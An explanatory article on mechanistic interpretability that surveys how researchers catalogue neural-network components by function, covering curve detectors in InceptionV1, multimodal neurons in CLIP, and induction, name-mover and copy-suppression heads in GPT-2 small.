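# Cataloguing the learned components of neural networks by function

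## What does it mean to catalogue a network's parts by function?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but an automatic procedure called training sets their values. The finished network may label photographs or continue a text very well, but it comes with no description of what its parts do. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to write that description. They pick out a part of the network, work out what it does and record it, much as an anatomist describes organs.

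Chris Olah, who helped found the field, compared the work in an informal 2022 note to reverse engineering a compiled program from its machine code. The network's weights correspond to the machine code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and a neuron or combination of neurons to a variable in the program. A catalogue is then roughly a list of the program's variables with their names restored. The comparison doesn't settle what counts as a part, and researchers still disagree. *Component* is a convenient word for anything that might get an entry, whether a neuron, an attention head, a feature, a circuit or a piece of the weights.

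### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A neuron is a single unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy case. Three earlier neurons have the outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights for them are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666.

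The nonlinear function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's output, called its activation, is therefore 0.666. Another neuron in the same example has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the neuron is inactive on this input.

Even these few numbers allow a crude description. The first neuron depends almost entirely on its third input, which supplies 0.606 of the 0.666. Finding out what that input stands for requires going back a layer and asking the same question there.

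Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their outputs are the next layer's inputs. In convolutional networks, a common type for images, a small set of weights slides across the whole image. A "neuron" in such a network usually means the whole sliding unit, which produces a map of activations, one for each position, instead of a single number.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer, from first to last, adds something to this list. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier token, then copies over a weighted mix of information from them. The other part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately and contains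 the transformer's neurons. An MLP neuron computes its activation from the residual stream. It then multiplies one fixed vector by that activation and adds the result back into the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

In many current models, neurons are slightly more complicated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function to make a "gate", and multiplies the gate by the other sum. The product can be negative, in which case the neuron adds its fixed vector with the sign reversed. Since positive and negative outputs can serve different functions, some researchers describe them separately and call each one a neuron pole.

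Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. The training program uses calculus to find the small change to each weight that would lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights together. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The loss measures only the final output, so nobody specifies that a particular neuron should respond to curves or to the Gospels. If a neuron ends up with a recognisable function, it developed through many small changes that each slightly improved the whole network's output.

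This history makes "function" an awkward word, because it has at least three senses. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to, whatever its history. Its selected-effect function is the effect that led some past process to select or retain it. Its design function is what its makers or users intend it to do. Experiments on a finished network give the most direct evidence about causal role, so catalogue entries mostly record that.

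### When one neuron is not one part

Many neurons seem to have more than one job, so a list of neurons is not enough to catalogue a network by function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a neuron that activates on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A component that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make the wiring hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those one at a time.

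Olah and colleagues got around this by using features as their unit of description. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that stands for some property of the input. A direction can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another.

Features in this sense could also explain the cat-and-car neuron. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap would do little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which people observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. People still dispute how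 common either is, and in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence for both had been misread.

To extract features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of features from a large learned list. The autoencoder is called sparse because only a handful of features should be active on any one token, though the list may hold tens of thousands. SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unworkable as units. That reason looks weaker now that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) has found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so both neurons and SAE features remain candidates for catalogue entries.

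A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task together. In InceptionV1, for example, neurons that detect windows and neurons that detect wheels feed a car detector, which responds when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for the item inside the network and for the property of the input. A "curve feature" may be a direction in activation space or an actual curve in a photograph. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents the content. In those terms, a catalogue has one entry per vehicle, and its label names the content.

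### What activates a component, and what it then causes

A functional description states which inputs make a component active and how its activity affects the rest of the network and the network's output. Much of the older work on neurons covered only the inputs. Researchers ran many texts or images through the network, collected the ones that activated a neuron most strongly, and described what they had in common.

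A description of when a neuron activates can miss much of what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion post by Shone and Dunlap, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the writer of the fourth Gospel, who is also called John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates, of the kind much past work relied on, does not mention John.

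The sign matters here too, because anyone who read the neuron's fixed vector without checking it would get the effect backwards. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of that vector.

What activates a component and what the network uses it for can also differ when both are easy to describe. InceptionV1 contains what Olah and colleagues call high-low frequency detectors, which activate when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They appear to help the network find the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. "Contrast in texture" and "cue for a boundary" are both correct labels for these neurons, but the first covers only what activates them and the second only how they seem to be used.

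Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and how later neurons use it. They treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary because, in their view, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one is willing to call a single concept. Inputs that seem unrelated may turn out to have something in common once it is clear what the network does with them.

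Describing a component's effect also requires deciding where to stop. The John neuron is near the end of its network and acts almost directly on the next token. A neuron in an early layer affects the output only through everything that comes after it, so saying that it "slightly changes the scores of thousands of tokens" would be true but useless. For early components, it makes more sense to name the later components that depend on them, which Olah and colleagues call their clients.

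### What goes into an entry

A usable entry needs both halves of the description and some context. Curve detectors, a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues studied closely, are a good example.

| Part of the entry | What it states | Example: curve detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Network, layer and position | InceptionV1, layer mixed3b |
| Input condition | What activates the component | A curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels, at one particular orientation |
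| Effect | What its activation causes | Helps activate later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature |
| Family | Other components that do the same job for different cases | Detectors for the same curve at other angles, which together cover the full circle |
| Evidence | Which tests support the description | Seven kinds, including drawn test images and a hand-written set of weights that largely reproduces the behaviour |
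| Scope | Where the description holds | Tested mainly on ImageNet photographs; rare or weak responses to other things remain possible |

Grouping neurons into families shortens the catalogue, since one description serves for many neurons, and also supports the description. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image that activated one curve detector, that detector gradually stopped responding and its neighbour in the family became active, as one would expect if the neurons detect the same shape at different angles.

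Scope is the easiest item to leave out of an entry. One of the field's old complaints about neurons, according to Shone and Dunlap, is that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset. An explanation drawn from news articles might not hold for computer code, so authors have to state in each entry which inputs they used.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of language models, already has many entries of a more mechanical kind. One describes an SAE feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It gives the feature's location (the residual stream on its way into block 8), the size of the learned list (24,576 features) and the text used to compute the statistics (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each). The neuron most correlated with the feature has a correlation of only 0.11, so no single neuron could replace it. The entry also lists the tokens whose scores the feature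 raises and lowers most, with "liness" at +0.95 and "yip" at −0.96. Software can fill in all of this without anyone judging what the feature is for. But the token lists show only the feature's direct effect on the output, and someone still has to turn them into a statement of function and test it.

### What a reference catalogue would have to achieve

To serve as a reference work, a catalogue must describe components accurately and cover most of the network, and its labels should also apply to other networks.

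It is hard to establish that a label is true, because a wrong label can fit nearly all the data. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies. Since dogs have fur, the two would respond to almost the same ordinary photographs. Only the fur detector would respond to a picture of a fur coat, but a researcher who never tried one could choose the wrong label and find that it passed most checks.

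How much of a network a catalogue covers depends partly on the network's size. GPT-2 XL, tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Understanding a few dozen of them may teach researchers a lot about how networks work. But if a dangerous mechanism is missing from the catalogue, a safety auditor can't infer anything about whether the model contains it unless the catalogue is nearly complete. In the same article, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises the similar worry that people may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they have the whole picture.

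Whether a label from one network applies to another depends on universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar data learn the same components. Olah and colleagues write that if it holds in a strong form, researchers might be able to fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for every vision model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compare this second case to anatomy in a world where no two species shared any organs, and where few people would study animals other than humans and some livestock.

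A catalogue that met all these demands still might not be the only correct one. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and none of these descriptions makes the others wrong. Likewise, a list of neurons and a list of circuits could both be accurate. Williams and colleagues would judge each by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

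The demands also conflict. The label "responds to shapes" would be true of a great many neurons in any vision network, and it gives a reader almost no information. A more specific label, such as "responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at this angle", is worth looking up but much more likely to be wrong about another network.

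## Which kinds of parts have been identified in image networks?

The first detailed catalogue of a network's parts covers InceptionV1, the photograph classifier used in the image examples so far. Google researchers published the network in 2014. Chris Olah began tracing its connections in 2018, and a group at OpenAI then studied it neuron by neuron, which seemed feasible because it has only about 10,000 neurons. From 2020 the group published its findings in the online journal Distill as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. That year the group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well.

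*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

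### Sorting the first five layers

For *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, the group sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families.

| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, together 85% |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor detectors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Line detectors (about 25%), colour contrast, textures, tiny curves, corners |
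| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (15 neurons, about 6%), textures, early curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, black-and-white detectors |
| mixed3b | 480 | Curve detectors (10 neurons, about 2%), object boundaries, circles, spirals, fur, early head detectors |

A Gabor filter responds to a light-dark edge at one angle and position. A complex Gabor detector also responds to an edge at one angle, but is much less sensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is darker. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour beside a roughly opposite one. *Distill*, an item about the article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, is the source of the 85% figure for the first layer and also reports more than a dozen groups by the fifth. Researchers had long known about the edge detectors in the first layer, but a detailed inventory of the detectors in later layers was new.

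The group assigned neurons to families by looking at images that activated them, the earlier neurons feeding into them and the later neurons using them. It wrote whole articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on others. The group acknowledged that the families were ad hoc: it suspected that some were real, but it had defined others for convenience or had little confidence in them. Many neurons in mixed3b did not fit any family. Some, for instance, seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to many other things.

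The percentages are therefore less precise than they look, since the share of "line detectors" depends on where someone draws the boundary between line detectors and Gabor-like ones. Automated labels had problems too. When the group compared its families with labels like those from an earlier method, Network Dissection, it found a neuron whose best match was "cat" but which seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

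### The evidence for curve detectors

The group chose curve detectors for a much closer look. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curve detectors fell between the two, and curves are easy to draw. The study took months instead of the expected week. Most of the detailed tests in Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), *Curve Detectors*, concern a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b.

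*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence, including feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, this always produced a curve, even when the program was also set to make the images differ from one another. Since the program adds only what raises the activation, the method shows that curves cause the response rather than merely accompany it. It reveals little about weaker activations, though, and a neuron that responds strongly to curves could respond weakly to something quite different.

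Photographs from the training set also provide evidence about the weaker activations. Cammarata labelled over 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated. The labels matched the activations well, with curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom.

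Strong activations are very rare, however. Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. Clear curves almost disappear when cases are counted by frequency alone, so Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, which gives that level's contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

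That is a modest figure for a neuron called a curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, with some evidence. When they traced which earlier neurons had driven the activation, they found that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But this check is limited because people who expect curves may see them too easily in a noisy image.

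Drawn images avoid the labelling problem, because whoever draws a curve knows its radius and angle. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, to test whether any shape pointing the right way would activate the neuron. Angles activated it somewhat, and rounding the corner step by step raised the activation. The tests also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

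The rotation test already described is a fourth kind of evidence. It also showed that each neuron's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at its preferred angle.

### How the weights build a curve

The remaining three kinds of evidence come from the wiring. A curve detector in mixed3b takes its input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in mixed3a. If *a*(*k*, *p*) is the activation of earlier neuron *k* at position *p*, and *w*(*k*, *p*) is the weight on it, the curve detector computes

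activation = ReLU( Σ *w*(*k*, *p*) × *a*(*k*, *p*) + *b* ),

where the sum runs over all earlier neurons and all 25 positions, and *b* is a constant. (The formula merges two steps of the real network and ignores a ReLU between them.) Each product in the sum is one earlier neuron's contribution at one position. These products are what Cammarata and colleagues used to find the faint curves.

The 25 weights connecting an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form a grid. They are positive along an arc and slightly negative or near zero around it, so the earlier neuron adds to the later one's sum wherever it detects a piece of curve lying along that arc. An earlier detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the arc, so it subtracts. Line detectors also contribute where the line runs along the arc's tangent. The sequence goes from Gabor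 filters to rough lines, then to lines and early curves, and finally to the curve detectors.

The opposing weights probably also remove erroneous responses that Cammarata and colleagues call echoes. The early curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but the detectors in mixed3b do not.

The sixth kind of evidence is how later neurons use the curve detectors' output. Neurons that rely on it, such as circle detectors, have strong weights from the curve detectors in the expected arrangement. If the curve detectors had fed mainly into colour detectors, for example, that would have cast doubt on the label.

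For the seventh, Olah wrote a replacement by setting the weights of a small curve-detecting network by hand, working from the explanation and not from the learned network's weights. The replacement had around 50,000 weights, but once those for one angle are settled, the others follow by rotation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves and found that the hand-written ones approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and angles. The hand-written neurons did not reproduce the learned ones' tolerance of different colours and textures.

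This is an unusually demanding test, because a vague explanation would not specify which numbers to write down. It shows that the described method is enough to detect curves. It does not show what else the original does, and InceptionV1's curve detectors have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain. The neurons also respond a little more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the marks on a clock face. Cammarata and colleagues offered several explanations for this but favoured none.

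Curve detectors are well studied, but it is not always clear which neurons belong to the family. InceptionV1 contains curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and the label "curve" starts to fit less well in the last of them, mixed4a. Neuron 406 in that layer appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen from the side, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, though they admit that this is a judgement call.

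### Recurring wiring patterns

The group found similar arrangements of weights throughout the network and called them motifs, a term from systems biology for patterns that recur in many biological networks.

The most common motif is a set of transformed copies of one neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trace this motif through InceptionV1 in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Rotated copies are common in the early layers. Colour detectors come in versions for different hues, and circle detectors come in different sizes, with the larger ones in later layers. Mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become common in the middle of the network.

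The mathematical name for this property is equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*).

For the curve detectors, *x* is an image patch, *g* is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn, and *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten neurons' activations. The left side is the list of activations for the rotated patch, and the right side is the list for the original patch with each activation moved one place along. The two sides are roughly equal.

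High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, show how rotated copies arise. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that the conv2d2 neurons feeding them fall into two clusters, one responding to fine texture and the other to smooth texture, both at any angle. Each detector has positive weights from the fine cluster on one side and negative weights on the other, with the pattern reversed for the smooth cluster. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for a different angle, and all fifteen detectors use the same two clusters.

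A second motif, union over cases, removes distinctions that earlier neurons made. Boundary detectors in mixed3b have similar weights from a high-low detector and from its reversed version, since either side of an object's edge can be blurred. Complex Gabor detectors do the same with pairs of Gabor filters that have light and dark swapped.

The most elaborate case concerns dogs. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train InceptionV1, contains around a hundred breeds, and the network has many neurons for them. Olah and colleagues followed one group of these neurons across four layers and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Neurons in each pathway have negative weights to those in the other, which sharpens the contrast. In the last step, other neurons combine the two pathways and respond to a head facing either way. They take their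 inputs from different places depending on the direction, so that the snout ends up in the same position. The researchers were surprised that training hadn't produced a much cruder detector that responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

Motifs make a catalogue shorter, but someone has to find the families first, and a copy can have exceptions that the rest of its family lacks. To check that the families it had found were real, the group trained a new network whose architecture forced half the neurons into sets of 16 rotated copies. The network classified photographs very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it still learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur, much like the families in InceptionV1. The architecture guaranteed rotated copies but did not determine what they would detect, so the group's prediction could have failed. The test was informal,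 and the group did not score how closely the families matched.

### People, places and emotions in CLIP

In 2021 researchers turned to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. Unlike InceptionV1's training, this encourages the model to connect pictures with names. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) surveys CLIP's image side and describes neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The best-known one responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry neuron" that neuroscientists had found in a human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actor and to her written name.

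The survey used quick methods, because each layer has thousands of neurons. For each neuron, the researchers looked at a feature visualisation, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* groups many of the results into three families:

- Region neurons respond to things associated with a place, from a whole hemisphere down to a single city. Some respond partly to people's ethnicity.
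- Person neurons respond to things associated with a particular person.
- Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions and other signs of a feeling.

Other neurons responded to art styles, numbers of objects and signs of digital editing. OpenAI considered most neurons in the version it examined "readily interpretable", but it had far less evidence for each one than researchers had gathered for the curve detectors. It also used a looser idea of what one neuron can represent, since a Spider-Man neuron responds to a range of loosely associated things, while a curve neuron responds to one shape.

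"Family" also has a looser meaning here. Two curve detectors differ by a rotation, so a reader who understands one understands the other. Two person neurons share only a type of subject, and a reader can infer almost nothing from one about whom the other responds to. Grouping person neurons organises the catalogue without making it much shorter.

Some findings mattered outside research. OpenAI found that CLIP had a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and a neuron that was active for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It also had a finance neuron that responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". This suggested an attack, and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by putting dollar signs on the picture.

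The survey found no San Francisco neuron in CLIP, although the model can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. The ability did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. The researchers thought the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction across many neurons. A catalogue with one entry per neuron would miss such a direction.

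### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 also had two large gaps, which Cammarata and colleagues found when they plotted the curve detectors in layer mixed3b around a circle by preferred angle. They suggested that another group of neurons, double curve detectors, helps fill these gaps, since each responds to curves at two very different angles. These neurons looked polysemantic, like the one that responds to cats and cars.

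Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked beyond single neurons by training sparse autoencoders on the same five layers. The training used 5 billion sampled activations, and the autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were neurons. Gorton then showed the network drawn curves, as the 2020 study had. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others filled several gaps by responding to curves at angles where no neuron did.

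One double curve detector, neuron 359, separated mainly into three features: a curve at one angle, a curve at the other, and a double curve. The double curve feature might have been a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton tested this by training two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activity, which encourages sparser descriptions. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate curves, but the result depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

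The features also helped with other neurons that were hard to catalogue. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the original group could not classify, separated into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A boundary detector that responded more strongly when one side was fur separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples without a systematic count. Layers such as mixed3b consist of parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and to save computation Gorton studied only the branch where the curve neurons are concentrated. A later run on the whole layer found that even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. The curve features remain valid, but the first search must have missed others that are spread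 across branches.

### A periodic table of visual features

Olah and colleagues hoped for a periodic table of features, which would depend on the same features forming in every vision network. Their evidence for this in 2020 was anecdotal. They had seen a few of the early families, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in several other networks.

The group also used the comparison with chemistry to defend its method. By a popular account, Dmitri Mendeleev found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them, before anyone knew why the pattern existed. Biologists likewise classified species before they had a theory of evolution. Sorting neurons into provisional families could be useful in the same way, even if no theory explains why the families form. The group left open whether its families were natural clusters or just a grouping that people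 find convenient.

Curve detectors have a natural order by angle, and Gorton found features that filled gaps in it. This is a small parallel to the discovery of elements that fitted the blank spaces in Mendeleev's table, which made the table convincing. Circle detectors can similarly be ordered by size, and colour detectors by hue. Nothing comparable predicts which families of detectors should exist. The group thought InceptionV1 probably had fur detectors because ImageNet has so many dogs, and they would be of little use in a network trained on photographs of buildings.

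## Which kinds of attention heads have been identified in language models?

Attention heads, which convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 lack, are the only components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, so the model needs them for any behaviour that depends on an earlier word. They are easier to list than neurons because there are far fewer of them. GPT-2 small, which researchers used for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 7 of layer 10 as 10.7.

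### Where a head looks and what it moves

Two separate sets of weights control a head, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The query-key weights, QK, determine which tokens the head draws on. The output-value weights, OV, determine what it moves from them. If *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at token *j*, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

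match(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i*) · QK *x*(*j*)

output(*i*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) × OV *x*(*j*),

where the sum runs over token *i* and all the tokens before it. *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. A function called softmax computes these shares from the matches, so that they are positive and add up to 1. With only two tokens and matches of 3 and 1, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12.

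Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and do opposite things with it. A label that gives only the attention pattern leaves out what the head does with the word.

Researchers can also work out what a head would do without running it on any text, because its OV weights are always the same. They take the vector for a token such as "Monday", usually after the first MLP has processed it, multiply it by OV and convert the result into next-token scores. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives a table with one column for each token the head might attend to. In a copying head, each token's column has a high score for that token. In a head that suppresses copying, that score is strongly negative. In a successor head, the "Monday" column has a high score for "Tuesday". The table covers only the head's direct effect on the output. It also assumes that the head attends to a single token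 and that the residual stream at that position holds information about that token alone, which is often untrue in real text.

### Heads that track position and repetition

Researchers first labelled heads mostly by their attention patterns. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues described positional heads, which attend to a fixed relative position; syntactic heads, which follow grammatical relations; and heads that attend to rare words. They could remove most other heads with almost no loss of quality, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *HydraHead*. The same year, Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads that follow particular grammatical relations in BERT, an early Google language model.

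The simplest positional type is the previous-token head, which attends one token back. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) tested for these heads by giving GPT-2 small a sequence of 100 random tokens, repeated once. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head that still attends to the previous token must be responding to position. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 attended to the previous token most strongly.

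Previous-token heads matter mainly because induction heads depend on them. An induction head continues a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after A B … A. For example, if a text mentions "Vera Ross" and later reaches "Vera" again, with each name a single token, the head raises the score of "Ross".

1. At "Ross", a previous-token head attends to "Vera" and adds information to the residual stream that "Vera" came just before.
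2. At the second "Vera", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches any position preceded by "Vera". The best match is "Ross", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV weights copy "Ross", which raises its score as the next token.

The first step must finish before the second begins, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

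The test for an induction head uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence, which tests its QK circuit, and raise that token's score, which tests its OV circuit. Wang and colleagues found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 passed both parts. Using random tokens rules out the possibility that the model predicted the token because it was plausible even without the repetition.

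*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links induction heads to language models' ability to predict better as a text goes on, which it measures by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that these heads appear abruptly during training, and that they appear later when the training contexts are longer.

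### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues also produced the best-known account of several types of head working together. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

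A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
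| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Makes the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
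| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Varies | Mostly replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The researchers found the heads by path patching, working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change act only through a chosen connection. If the gap between the two scores shrank, the head had been supplying useful information along that connection. They first identified the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

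Wang and colleagues also tested what each class of head does. For the name movers, they used the OV weights to compute what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. By patching in activations from sentences with altered names or positions, the researchers could reverse either signal separately. The resulting gap was roughly

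gap ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*,

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. When the position signal is reversed and the name signal is correct, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured gap was −0.99. Either way the model prefers "John". The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name was than on what it was.

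The position signal also involves an unusual use of induction heads. They would ordinarily predict "went" after the second "John", since "went" followed the first. Here, later heads use their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this works, and they did not have time for some checks of the induction and duplicate-token heads' weights.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when they removed all three name movers. The gap fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for most of the loss. Part of this self-repair comes from the negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. The researchers labelled eight heads "backup", using a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of these closely resemble name movers, while the other four attend to and copy the names in different ways.

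The circuit reproduces 87% of the gap on its own, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that made the two gaps differ by as much as 3.09. The circuit also contains no MLPs, although the model fails at the task when the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so these must do something important that the seven classes of heads don't describe.

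### Suppressing, incrementing and retrieving

Removing both negative name movers from the circuit widens the gap from about 3.10 to 4.07, so on this task they make the model worse. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general explanation. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, earlier heads likewise predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses the right answer.

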